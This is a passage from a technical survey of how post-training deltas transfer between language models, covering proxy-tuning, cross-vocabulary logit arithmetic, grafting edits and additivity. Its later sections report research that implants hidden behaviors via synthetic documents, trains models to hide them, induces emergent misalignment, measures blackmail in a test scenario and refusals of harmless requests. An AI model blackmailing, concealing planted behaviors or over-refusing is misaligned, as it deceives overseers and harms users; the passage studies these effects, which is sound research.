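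"An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models" combined pretraining at one size with post-training at another in Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon models. A large base model with a small model's delta got nearly 70% of the gain in factual accuracy between the small and large post-trained models. A small base model with a large model's delta gained more in helpfulness than the opposite combination did. Post-training a large model therefore adds something that the small pair's delta lacks. GPT-4 graded both qualities. In a check on 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators only 61% of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, although the researchers sided with GPT-4 in 77% of the 30 disagreements they examined.

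In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues used the same formula, which they called proxy-tuning, and compared it with direct post-training. They added the logit delta of Llama 2 7B Chat to the 13B and 70B base models. The table gives the 70B scores and the gap recovered, which is calculated from those scores.

| Test | 7B Chat | 70B base | 70B base + 7B delta | 70B Chat | Gap recovered |
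|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaFarm (wins on open-ended instructions, %) | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 | 97% |
| GSM8K | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 | 53% |
| ToxiGen (toxic continuations, %, lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9 | 42.3 | 59.2 | 68.3 | 65% |
| TruthfulQA, open answers | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 | 121% |

The 88% that Liu and colleagues report is an average of widely varying results. The delta reproduces almost all of the change in how the model responds to instructions and hateful text, but only half of the improvement in arithmetic. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, the steered 70B model gave truthful answers 92.3% of the time, against 85.8% for the official chat model, but was slightly less informative, at 92.8% against 93.8%. As the researchers increased α, truthfulness kept rising, but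 informativeness peaked at 0.4. They suggest that stronger guidance makes the model decline to answer more often.

A logit delta can also transfer a format that the target model would almost never produce on its own. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on GSM8K's worked solutions, which put the final answer after four hash marks. With that model's delta added, the larger models used the marker in at least 99.7% of their answers. The 70B base model's GSM8K score rose from 9.6 to 53.9. The small fine-tuned model scored 40.6, and a 70B model fine-tuned directly scored 67.9.

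### The cost in model runs

Adding a weight delta is a one-time step, and the resulting model runs at normal speed. Applying a logit delta requires running the target and two small models for every token, with all three in memory. Judging roughly by the number of weights, steering a 70B model with a pair of 7B models takes 20% more arithmetic per token (84 billion weights instead of 70 billion), while steering a 13B model with the same pair more than doubles the arithmetic. The three models can run in parallel on separate hardware, so the delay can be smaller than the extra arithmetic suggests.

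Mitchell and colleagues used speculative decoding to reduce the delay. The small post-trained model writes a block of tokens on its own, and then each of the two base models scores the whole block in one run. The program keeps the tokens that the combined formula would have chosen and resumes from the first disagreement. On questions from an online forum, using blocks of eight tokens raised Llama 2 70B's speed from 6.1 to 15.1 tokens per second without changing the text. The official 70B chat model ran at 9.3 tokens per second without speculative decoding, which would have sped it up too.

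*Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) generates answers by contrasting a post-trained model with its base model, choosing tokens that post-training made more likely. Developers can then fine-tune a model of any size or architecture on the resulting text. Unlike adding a delta, this requires a training run, but the two contrasted models are needed only to generate the dataset, and the fine-tuned model runs alone.

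### Changing the strength at every token

A fixed α gives the small model's logit difference the same weight whether a token states a fact or sets the form of an answer. In *On Giant's Shoulders*, Fan, Lu and colleagues (2024) choose α anew at each step. They measure how far fine-tuning moved the small model's next-token distribution, using the KL divergence in both directions, and pick the α that moves the large model's distribution about as far. This assumes that fine-tuning would shift models of different sizes by the same amount at each token.

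Fan and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning small models on mathematics, question answering and summarization, and adding their logit deltas to Llama 2 13B. Averaged over five tests, the 13B base model scored 29.93, a fixed α (as in proxy-tuning) 44.43, the changing α 46.09 and direct fine-tuning 47.79. They say their method closes 96.4% of the gap, but that figure is the method's score divided by the score from direct fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues' 95% is also a ratio of scores. The changing α closes 90% of the gap between the base model and direct fine-tuning, against 81% for the fixed α. This is a modest improvement, and it requires solving a small optimization problem for every token.

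### Three ways to cross between vocabularies

The formula assumes that each position in the logit lists stands for the same token in every model. Models from different developers usually have different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, so position 5,000 may stand for unrelated pieces of text in two models' lists. Some tokens may also exist in only one model. If one tokenizer has a token for "hypothesis" and another splits the word into "hypo" and "thesis", the second model has no single logit to match the first model's logit for "hypothesis".

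Open-ended text needs a rule for matching the whole vocabulary, but when only a few answers are possible, one can match their tokens by hand. Liu and colleagues did this to steer GPT-3.5, whose weights OpenAI has not published, on multiple-choice questions about recent news. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 7B on articles retrieved for these questions, then added the change in its scores for the letters A to D to GPT-3.5's scores for the same letters. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2% to 56.5%, although the updated Llama model scored only 37.2%.

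*Cross-model Control* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) matches tokens by spelling. It pairs each token in the target model's vocabulary with the identical token in the other model's vocabulary, if there is one. An older method matches the remaining tokens by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one string into another. This can pair "ultimate" with "estimate", which has an unrelated meaning. *Cross-model Control* therefore considers only tokens that begin with the target token or form the beginning of it, such as "ultimately", "ult" and "u", and chooses the closest of these by edit distance. "Ultimate" then receives the adjustment for "ultimately".

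Their method trains a tiny model, with 110 million weights, to produce the whole adjustment instead of taking the difference of two models. They add its output to that of a frozen Llama 2 7B and train it on 52,000 examples of following instructions. They then add the tiny model to other models without further training. On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with a reference model's, this raised Llama 2 13B from 5.3% to 39.0% wins and Mistral 7B, which has another vocabulary, from 6.8% to 33.3%. Fine-tuning these models directly gave 75.2% and 79.9%, so the tiny model closed 48% and 36% of the gap between the original and fine-tuned models. It closed 41% on Llama 2 7B itself, which needed no tokenizer mapping, so the mapping explains little of the shortfall.

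The cruder mapping, plain edit distance, can also work. In *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025), Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues used it to steer Llama, OLMo and EXAONE models of 32 to 70 billion weights with a pair of 1.5-billion-weight Qwen models. All three larger models improved on a set of 500 competition problems, EXAONE by 25.9 percentage points.

Matching tokens by spelling is still an approximation. Suppose the target model has a single token for "ultimate", but the small model's tokenizer splits the word so that "ult" comes first. The small model's score for "ult" covers every word that starts with those letters, yet the full adjustment is applied to the target's token for "ultimate".

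**One byte at a time.** Computers store text as bytes, each with one of 256 values, and a plain English letter takes one byte. Bytes therefore give all models a common vocabulary. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (Hayase, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents ByteSampler, which computes a model's probability for the next byte without retraining the model. If the text so far ends in "hypot", ByteSampler works as follows.

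1. It lists the token sequences that spell out the text so far, allowing the last token to run past the end, as "hypothesis" does. It leaves out sequences that the tokenizer would never produce. OLMo 2's tokenizer, for example, always writes " world" as one token and never as " wor" and "ld".
2. It runs the model to get the probability of each sequence.
3. It groups the sequences by the byte that comes after "hypot" and adds up the probabilities in each group. If the sequences ending in "hypothesis", "hypothetical" and "hypotenuse" have probabilities 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and there are no others, the next byte is "h" with probability 5/6 and "e" with probability 1/6.
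4. After a byte has been chosen, it removes the sequences that don't fit, extends the rest, and repeats.

To transfer post-training, the program does this for all three models and applies the formula to the 256 possible bytes instead of the tokens. The conversion makes predictions only slightly worse: OLMo 2 1B needs 0.87 bits per character to predict English text this way, compared with 0.85 using ordinary tokens. The list of sequences stays short because only the last few bytes of the text can be split in more than one way. Generation is slower, since an English token covers about 4.5 characters and each byte needs its own step. The method works with byte-pair encoding, the most common type of tokenizer, but not with every type.

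Hayase and colleagues used it to steer Llama 3.1 8B with the base and instruct versions of OLMo 2 1B. The models come from different developers and have different pretraining runs, sizes and tokenizers. On GSM8K, the Llama base model scored 55.3, the OLMo instruct model 51.9 and the steered Llama 76.6. On MMLU, the scores were 27.8, 35.2 and 59.5. Steering raised Llama's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 0.9% to about the same as the OLMo instruct model's 33.5%.

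The delta raised the MMLU score mostly by enabling Llama to use knowledge it already had. The models had to reason in writing without seeing examples, and base Llama's 27.8 is close to what guessing gives on four options. Lin and colleagues measured 66.8 for the same base model in a different format. The comparison lacks a Llama 3.1 8B with its own post-training. If the 86.5 that Lin and colleagues found for the official instruct model on GSM8K is comparable, the small OLMo pair recovered about two-thirds of the gap between the base and instruct models.

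**A vocabulary bridge.** *Logit Grafting*, whose abstract appears on the site of the machine learning conference ICML, also transfers a delta between families. The abstract calls its mapping a "vocabulary bridge" but does not define it. Any fixed mapping between vocabularies can take the form of a table M, with a row for each target token and a column for each source token:

adjustment for target token v = Σ_u M(v, u) · [s_P(u) − s_B(u)]

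When spelling rules map tokens between two vocabularies, each row of the mapping table contains a single 1. A table could also spread a row's weight over several source tokens. With a bridge between the vocabularies, the logit delta from a 1.5B Qwen model raises LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy on GSM8K by 15%, which could mean percentage points or a relative gain over the starting score.

Within one model family, *Logit Grafting* reports that a logit delta from 1.5B models closes 84 to 92% of the accuracy gap between a 7B base model and its post-trained version on mathematics tests. The steered 7B model also does better than the small post-trained model on most tests of alignment and truthfulness. Other experiments show that such strong results from so small a source are not typical.

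### Which abilities carry over poorly

In *RAST*, Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) added deltas from models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics to larger Qwen 2.5 base models. Their 1.5B delta recovered only 41% of a 7B model's gap on a set of competition problems and 50% on GSM8K. They attribute part of this weakness to a mismatch between the prompts used to train and test the 1.5B pair. The larger pairs did not have this mismatch. The table gives the gap recovered on the 32B base model for four of the six tests.

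| Source pair | MATH500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 40.2% | 12.9% | 37.9% | 7.7% |
| 7B | 81.9% | 34.5% | 53.9% | 50.0% |
| 14B | 95.3% | 74.3% | 61.7% | 84.6% |

Ouyang and colleagues hypothesized that the changes reinforcement learning makes to a model's outputs are largely independent of its size. The table counts against a strong version of this hypothesis, since the 14B delta does better than the 7B delta on every test. For the largest pair, recovery was smallest on AIME, a competition with much harder problems, where the steered 32B model reached 18.3% against 27.6% for the one trained directly. The difference in size between donor and target also matters. On AIME, the 7B delta recovered 123% of the 14B model's gap but only about half of the 32B model's.

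Long reasoning is even harder to transfer. Zhang and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 32B with a 1.5B model trained on long solutions written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Across six tests of mathematics, science and programming, the delta closed 45% of the gap to a 32B model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and 30% of the gap to one fine-tuned on 800,000. On the 2025 AIME, the steered model scored 19.2%, barely above the 18.8% of the small reasoning model alone. Further training the small model on mathematics problems that either it or the target had got wrong raised the mathematics scores a little but lowered the programming score from 54.1 to 52.4.

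Specialized knowledge transfers poorly for a reason that shows when one regroups the formula. With α at 1,

s_T + (s_P − s_B) = s_P + (s_T − s_B)

so the steered model is also the small post-trained model plus whatever the larger base model gained from its size. If that gain doesn't help with the task, the large model adds nothing. Liu and colleagues met this case when they used Code Llama 7B Python, a model with much further training on code, to steer Llama 2 13B. The steered model solved 65.7% of the problems on one programming test, less than the 68.9% of the small code model alone and the 78.6% of a 13B model with the same code training.

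A very weak donor can make the target worse. In Fan and colleagues' test with a fixed α, TinyLlama, with 1.1 billion weights, lowered Llama 2 13B's score from 46.1 to 31.5 on TruthfulQA and from 51.3 to 39.9 on MMLU. A changing α limited the drops, giving 37.1 and 48.3, both still below the untuned model's scores. In Wu and colleagues' test, a proxy-tuning pair of 110 million weights lowered Llama 2 70B's win rate from 11.6% to 8.6%. The small model's post-training had changed its probabilities in ways that suited its limited abilities, and those changes overrode better predictions in the target.

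Low-probability tokens also add noise, because the ratio of two tiny probabilities can be huge by chance. Mitchell and colleagues tried ignoring the larger base model's influence except on the small post-trained model's most likely tokens. The mildest filter lowered factual errors per answer from 0.300 to 0.289, but stricter ones raised them to about 0.35.

### Few changed tokens

*Logit Grafting* found that the delta changes only 4 to 13% of generated tokens, mostly where many continuations were plausible. Ouyang and colleagues measured something similar by giving the base model text written by the reinforcement-learning model and checking how often the base model's first choice agreed. It agreed for over 95% of tokens at each of the three sizes tested, with each average covering 50 solutions.

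Changing a small share of tokens can change the answer a lot, because every later token depends on the changed ones. In a 400-token solution, 4 to 13% is 16 to 52 changed tokens, and a single "Wait" can start a second attempt at the problem. Proxy-tuning also changes some kinds of token more than others. In the arithmetic answers Liu and colleagues studied, it raised the probability of the chosen token by an average of 0.131 on the left side of an equation, where the model sets up the calculation, and by 0.056 on the right side, where only one result is correct.

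### Outputs without shared weights

A logit delta can cross between lineages because it doesn't refer to any position in the weights. For a small weight delta τ,

s_P − s_B ≈ Jτ

where J is the matrix of derivatives from the argument about subliminal learning. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* uses the same first-order approximation to explain how generated text can carry a weight delta. If one reorders the source model's units by a permutation Q, the delta becomes Qτ and the derivatives become JQᵀ, but their product stays Jτ. The coordinates that prevent a weight delta from working in an unrelated model have dropped out.

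The target model still has to respond to the adjustment in the right way, which is more likely when the models' outputs are similar. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B on the same instructions and compared how the logits shifted on an example question. The shifts looked much alike in all three, even across the two model families. Base models learn to predict much the same kinds of text, so their next-token probabilities probably resemble each other far more than their weights do.

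These results are good evidence that much of post-training's effect on outputs transfers, even between unrelated models, though difficult reasoning and specialized skills transfer less well. This doesn't imply that post-training occupies a separate part of the weights. Suppose a developer trained a new network from random weights until its outputs matched those of Llama 2 7B Chat exactly. Its logit delta relative to the Llama 2 7B base would be the same, so it would steer the 70B model equally well. But its weights would differ from the base model's in every layer, as much as those of any unrelated model.

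## Whether post-training can be added separately from other changes to the base

A developer who changes a base model, for example by teaching it new facts, would normally have to post-train it again. Adding the old post-training delta avoids this, but it gives the same result only if the two changes don't interfere with each other. This is a stricter requirement than the delta working on the new base at all.

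Let τ(X) be the delta that a fixed post-training recipe produces when applied to base model X. The old delta is then τ(B), and the target is T = B + δ.

| Property | What has to hold | What to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Portability | The old delta turns the target into a working assistant | T + τ(B) with T |
| Additivity | The sum behaves about like the target after its own post-training | T + τ(B) with T + τ(T) |
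| Independence | Post-training learns the same thing from either base | τ(B) with τ(T) |

Independence implies additivity, because if post-training produces the same delta on two bases, adding one base's delta to the other gives the same model as post-training the other directly. Additivity can hold without independence, since different deltas can have the same effect. The transfers between Llama 3.0 and 3.1 demonstrated portability, but they can't test additivity because Meta post-trained the two models with different recipes.

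### An edit learned on the base and added to the finished model

*Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) provides the most thorough test. It uses synthetic document fine-tuning, in which researchers write a large set of invented news articles, reports and memos and train a model to predict them, so that it comes to believe what they describe. Ideally, researchers would train the model on the documents before post-training, but then every change to the documents would require a new post-training run, so most train the finished assistant on them directly. Nutter and colleagues instead train the base model B on the documents, which gives a weight change δ, and add δ to the post-trained model P. They call this grafting. As with continued pretraining, P + δ equals (B + δ) + τ, where τ is the old post-training delta, so grafting gives the same weights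 as adding τ to the edited base.

They tried this with documents describing four hidden behaviors, such as self-promotion and putting animal welfare first. One measure is how well the model still separates real things from made-up ones that appear in none of the documents. It is the average probability of calling things like Mount Everest real, minus the same average for inventions like the drug tavoxidine. Another measure is preference consistency. The model chooses between the two items in pairs drawn from a set of 500, and the score runs from 0 if its choices are random to 100 if they are certain. A language model also graded how strongly each model showed the intended behavior. The table gives averages over the four behaviors.

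| Model | Intended behavior | Belief in the documents' own inventions | Real vs. made-up separation | Preference consistency | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untouched | 24.5 | 25.1 | 87.4 | 65.3 | 80.7 |
| Qwen3-14B, grafted | 53.6 | 98.1 | 69.7 | 44.5 | 77.6 |
| Qwen3-14B, trained directly | 60.9 | 95.1 | 31.4 | 33.4 | 75.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, untouched | 27.2 | 38.5 | 78.0 | 84.8 | 78.6 |
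| Llama 3.3 70B, grafted | 42.5 | 97.8 | 66.1 | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained directly | 74.6 | 94.8 | 22.6 | 41.6 | 72.7 |

Both methods made the models believe the invented claims in the documents, but direct training made them more credulous about unrelated claims than grafting did. The directly trained Qwen put the chance that Harry Potter is real at 55%, compared with 25% for the grafted model and 1% for the untouched one. On Llama, grafting raised the behavior score by 15 points, compared with 47 for direct training, even though the grafted model believed the invented claims just as firmly. The gap shrank to 2 points after further training that taught the models to hide the behavior and replayed some examples of it.

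A weaker edit doesn't explain why the grafted models were less damaged, at least for the five false facts that Nutter and colleagues taught Qwen3-14B. They stopped direct training when the model's belief in the facts matched the grafted model's. The grafted model then had a belief score of 81.8, a separation of 80.5 and a preference consistency of 60.1, compared with 84.2, 60.3 and 33.1 for the directly trained model. Some of the damage from direct training is avoidable. Putting a special tag in front of every document cut the directly trained Qwen's belief in made-up things from 58.8% to 27.7%, but it also weakened the intended behavior by about 13 points.

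On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, direct training did less harm, so grafting had less to prevent. Separation started at 83.8 and fell to 79.5 with the graft and 77.0 with direct training. Preference consistency started at 67.7 and fell to 63.4 with the graft and 56.8 with direct training. The graft also produced slightly more of the intended behavior (54.3 against 50.3). These results cover one behavior and one training run.

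These results are good evidence that an edit learned on the base also works on the assistant without much damage, but they don't establish that the two changes are additive. If the changes were perfectly additive, grafting the edit onto the assistant would give a model equivalent to one made by training the finished assistant on the documents. Grafting is useful because it works better than that training, so the changes are not perfectly additive.

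### The same edit made before post-training

A direct test of additivity compares the sum with a model that learned the documents first and then went through post-training. Nutter and colleagues built such a model from the Qwen3-14B base. They couldn't repeat Qwen's own post-training, so they used 200,000 examples of chat, science and software engineering. Let M be the base after training on animal-welfare documents mixed with ordinary educational text, and C the base after the same amount of ordinary text alone. They post-trained both in the same way and built the graft from the difference between them:

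control = C + τ(C)

mid-trained model = M + τ(M)

graft = control + (M − C) = M + τ(C)

The graft and the mid-trained model contain the same edited base. They differ only in the weights post-training started from, so any difference in their behavior means that the effects of the base edit and post-training don't simply add. Direct training here means training the control model on the documents.

| Measure | Control | Graft | Mid-trained | Trained directly |
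|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 81.8 | 64.5 | 91.8 | 2.5 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 74.9 | 63.7 | 73.7 | 54.3 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 45.3 | 44.0 | 49.0 | 36.8 |
| Preference consistency | 17.6 | 14.3 | 16.3 | 10.8 |
| Refusals of harmless requests | 5.0 | 31.8 | 7.4 | 47.0 |
| Intended behavior | 28.6 | 72.4 | 45.9 | 65.8 |

The graft is closer to the mid-trained model than the directly trained model is on nine of the paper's twelve capability and behavior measures, but it isn't very close. Compared with the mid-trained model, it scores 27 points lower on GSM8K, refuses four times as many harmless requests, and shows the intended behavior much more strongly. It also gives made-up things a 50% chance of being real, against 61% for the directly trained model, while the mid-trained model is only 5 points above the control. Post-training after training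 on the documents evidently repaired much of the damage the documents had done and weakened what they were meant to teach. The graft misses both effects because its post-training delta comes from a model that wasn't trained on the documents.

The comparison with direct training also depends on the learning rate. In a single run at a fifth of the main setting's rate, the directly trained model had a behavior score of 56.7 and scored 87% on GSM8K. Both scores are closer to the mid-trained model's than the graft's are.

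A larger experiment shows the same erosion. Other researchers had trained Nvidia's Nemotron Super, a model with 120 billion weights, on documents about a constitution, a written statement of how an AI should behave. They released checkpoints with and without this training. Nutter and colleagues calculated the difference between the two models before post-training, then added it to the post-trained version of the control, which had not been trained on the documents. The table gives the share of runs in which each model used blackmail in a test scenario.

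| Stage | Control | Constitution before post-training | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before post-training | 19% | 0% | not applicable |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 37% | 31.5% | 1.2% |
| After reinforcement learning | 45% | 32.5% | 0.2% |

Post-training undid most of the constitution's effect. After supervised fine-tuning, the mid-trained model and the control differ by only 5.5 points, hardly more than chance could produce with 400 samples per model. The graft nearly eliminates blackmail because no post-training follows the edit. Nutter and colleagues count this as an advantage of grafting, and it is one for someone who wants a model that doesn't blackmail people. But a developer who used a graft to predict the effect of real mid-training on the same documents would greatly overestimate the benefit. For such predictions, Nutter and colleagues recommend grafting only to find the direction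 of the effect.

### When edits add well and when they don't

Where an edit is trained matters more than how far that starting point is from the model that receives it. Nutter and colleagues trained animal-welfare adapters at several checkpoints of OLMo-3-32B, from just before post-training to the finished model, and added each adapter to all the checkpoints on its branch. On the final Instruct model, preference consistency was 61.3 without an adapter, 63.4 with the adapter trained before post-training, and 31.9 to 44.2 with the later adapters. Separation fell from 72.1 to 69.5 with the early adapter and to between 41.8 and 48.7 with the later ones. The later adapters did this damage even on the checkpoints where they were trained, while the early one did little damage anywhere on the branch. However, the early adapter produced less of the intended behavior, scoring 42.4 against 57.0 for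 the adapter trained on the final Instruct model.

The format of the training data also matters. Nutter and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on conversations containing bad medical or financial advice, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Training the assistant directly produced misaligned answers 15% of the time with the medical data and 17% with the financial data. Training the base on the same data and grafting the change onto the assistant at normal strength produced almost none (0.13% and 0%), though the graft was slightly larger than the change from direct training. Multiplying the graft by 3 raised the rate to 15.8% for the medical data, and multiplying it by 2.5 raised the rate to 12.2% for the financial data. Nutter and colleagues saw this loss of strength only with conversational data. Ruan and colleagues also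 train an adapter on the base and merge it into the assistant, but they first have the assistant rate its confidence in each training example. They find that this produces a better model than consulting the assistant only at the merge.

*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) gives a clearer counterexample. Adding two fine-tunes for different tasks preserved performance on one task but lost most of it on the other, whether the fine-tunes changed all the weights or used LoRA. Those sums scored 44.7% and 46.7%, while the sum of two very small fine-tunes, each changing a weight matrix in a single direction, scored 73.6%. The paper attributes the interference to the tasks' shared format, since an update triggered by its task's prompt format also acts on the other task's prompts. Synthetic documents look unlike chat, which may be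 why edits learned from them add so well. Each result in this experiment comes from a single run.

Addition also ignores order, while training does not. In the Qwen experiment, reading the documents before post-training gave a GSM8K score of 91.8, and reading them afterward gave 2.5. No single sum can match both. *Commutator Memory* (2026) measures this kind of difference directly, by training on two sets of data in both orders and subtracting the resulting weights. With one step of plain gradient descent on each, the difference is

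η²(H₂g₁ − H₁g₂)

where η is the learning rate, and g and H are the first and second derivatives of the loss on each dataset. The steps commute only if this difference is zero. When the paper applied small edits along such differences to Qwen3-4B, however, their effects on the loss added up to within 4.3% on average. Fixed changes to the weights can therefore add up almost exactly even though the training that produced them depended on order.

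Some training can't be additive even in principle. Nutter and colleagues give the example of training a model not to exploit flaws in its tests, which teaches the model something only if it already exploits them. A delta from a model without the behavior would contain no correction for it.

### Benchmark scores and angles between deltas

Cao and colleagues found that their additive rule explained over 99% of the variation in scores, with a slope of 98%, and they take this as a sign that post-training transfers almost without loss. That fit pools tests of very different difficulty, so the table applies the rule to six individual tests of the 70B model. The predicted sum is the source's gain from post-training plus the target's base score.

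| Benchmark | Source base | Source post-trained | Target base | Predicted sum | Actual sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank (calling software tools) | 37.9 | 85.2 | 13.3 | 60.6 | 82.9 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 27.5 | 50.0 | 16.2 | 38.7 | 49.8 |
| MGSM (word problems in several languages) | 9.4 | 84.1 | 18.3 | 93.0 | 84.1 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 14.3 | 40.6 | 22.8 | 49.1 | 42.2 |
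| GSM8K | 4.4 | 93.3 | 1.3 | 90.2 | 92.3 |
| MMLU | 78.8 | 82.0 | 78.5 | 81.7 | 81.7 |

The rule misses by 22 points on API-Bank and 11 on MATH. Over the eleven benchmarks with base scores, it is off by 5.8 points on average and explains 72% of the variation. A simpler guess, that the sum will score the same as the source's post-trained model, is off by 1.2 points and explains 99%. At 8B, the rule is off by 4.0 points and the simpler guess by 2.0. Including the target's base score therefore makes the prediction worse, probably because that score partly reflects the form of the answers, which the delta corrects.

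This is strong evidence that Llama's post-training is portable, but the two bases are too alike to show that their separate abilities add up. The calculation may also have inflated the 99%. Cao and colleagues report a single coefficient, which suggests a line through the origin, and statisticians often measure the fit of such lines against zero rather than against the average score. Measured against zero, the rule's fit to the same eleven 70B scores is 98.8%, even though it misses one of them by 22 points.

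Cao and colleagues also compared the directions of deltas. The delta of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had a cosine similarity close to zero with that of a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The instruct deltas of Llama 3.0 and 3.1 were notably similar, which they attribute to shared post-training data. They think these results suggest that the deltas from different kinds of training lie in separate, perpendicular parts of the weight space.

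The similarity between the two instruct deltas is informative, but the near-zero values are weaker evidence because two random directions among eight billion weights are almost always nearly perpendicular. Perpendicular changes can also interact, since additivity depends on the interaction term δᵀHτ, which can be nonzero even when δᵀτ is zero. For example, if an output is the product of two weights that both start at zero, changing either one alone has no effect, but changing both does.

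*ACLArena* (2026) reports a similarly low cosine, about 0.08, for Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning on one domain after another. The cosine is between the total weight change after the first domain, mathematics, and the total after later ones. The paper concludes that later training almost entirely rotated the mathematics direction away, but a cosine like this doesn't show whether the earlier skill survived. A later change perpendicular to the mathematics delta and about twelve times as long would give the same cosine and leave that delta intact.

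### Equal learning and unequal loss of refusal

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) provide the best evidence against independence in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They made six copies of OLMo 2 1B after 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained each on another 500 million tokens from a different source. One source was general web text, and another was safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six copies then received identical supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusing harmful requests, and scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability.

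Further post-training reduced refusal more in the web model than in the safety model. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train both models to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The web model reached 59.4% accuracy and the safety model 58.7%, but their refusal rates on harmful requests fell by 16.9 and 6.1 points respectively. On another arithmetic task, accuracy was again almost equal (40.0% and 39.8%), and refusal fell by 18.2 and 10.5 points. Under preference optimization it fell by 32.2 and 24.0 points, and the web model also lost more in another model family, Pythia. None of this training rewarded or punished refusal, so the loss was a side effect, and its size depended on the data the base was last trained on.

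The order of training also mattered. Preference optimization lowered refusal on one test by 50.7 points when the model had been trained on safety text and then filtered web text, and by 34.8 points when the order was reversed. The size of the weight change doesn't explain the difference between the web and safety models, since preference optimization changed the weights of both by about 0.17% in a single run.

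But the safety model also refused more harmless requests, and a classifier that judged the harm in the models' answers found at most a weak difference between them. Both models scored at chance on MMLU, so their equal scores are little evidence that they have equal general ability. The protection also shrank as the final 500 million tokens became a smaller share of pretraining, from 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens to 3.0 after 504 billion and about 0.5 after 4 trillion. A short final stretch of ordinary pretraining may therefore make little difference to post-training in a fully trained model, but the documents in the Qwen experiment changed the outcome of post-training substantially with only 27 million tokens.

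### Why changes can add up when training is not independent

The second-order expansion behind the interaction term shows how additivity can hold without independence. The gradient of the post-training loss at the target differs from the gradient at the source by about Hδ. Training follows the gradient, so independence requires the whole vector Hδ to be negligible. The old delta τ lowers the loss by about as much on the target as it did on the source if δᵀHτ, the dot product of Hδ and τ, is negligible. This product can be zero even when Hδ is large, and post-training the target afresh would then take a different route. If that route reaches about the same loss, adding the old delta will work about as well as fresh training on what the loss rewards.

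Two deltas that raise a task score equally can still differ in their other effects. Suppose the task score is u + v, where u and v are two of the weights, and each unit increase in v lowers refusal by 20 points. Post-training changes (u, v) by (0.2, 0.8) in the original base and by (0.8, 0.2) in the target. Adding either delta to the target raises its task score by one point, so the task score is additive. But the original base's delta lowers refusal by 16 points, while the target's own delta lowers it by 4. A developer who tested only the task would conclude that post-training could be added separately.

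A short delta is less likely to interact strongly with other changes to the base. According to *What a Weight Update Buys* (2026), a released preference-optimization stage moves the weights by 0.01 to 0.1 percent of their length, supervised fine-tuning by about 10 percent, and a stretch of pretraining by about a third. But a delta's length doesn't reliably predict its side effects. In the OLMo 2 experiment, changes of 0.17 percent removed a quarter to a third of the refusals.

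Lu and colleagues didn't add one model's post-training delta to another. Adding the web model's delta to the safety model would show whether the loss of refusal transfers with the delta or depends on the base it is added to.

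## How many dimensions a post-training delta has

People who regard post-training as a thin adjustment often call it low-dimensional. They can mean four things by that:

- The delta is small compared with the weights.
- The delta has low rank, so it changes each weight matrix in only a few independent directions.
- A few directions in the model's activations control a behavior.
- Training works almost as well when it can adjust only a few quantities, so that the delta stays inside a small subspace of all possible weight changes.

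Any of these can be true while the others are false.

### Size and rank in a 3 by 3 matrix

A weight matrix W with rows (2, 0, 1), (1, 3, 0) and (0, 1, 2) has a length of 4.47, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The table gives three possible deltas for W.

| Delta | Rows | Length relative to W | Rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D₁ | (0.01, 0, 0), (0, 0.01, 0), (0, 0, 0.01) | 0.4% | 3 | 3 |
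| D₂ | (1, 1, 1), (2, 2, 2), (3, 3, 3) | 145% | 1 | 1 |
| D₃ | (1, 0, 0), (0, 0.1, 0), (0, 0, 0.1) | 23% | 3 | 1.02 |

D₁ is tiny but has full rank, because it changes the output a little in each of three independent directions. D₂ is larger than W but has rank one. For an input x, it adds (x₁ + x₂ + x₃) times the vector (1, 2, 3), so it always changes the output along the same line.

D₃ also has rank three, but 98% of its squared length lies in one direction. Plain rank doesn't register this, so researchers also use softer measures. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one pieces in mutually perpendicular directions, and the strengths of the pieces, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, are its singular values. Rank is the number of singular values above zero. Stable rank is

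(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

which stays close to 1 when one direction dominates, however many weak ones there are.

### How far post-training moves the weights

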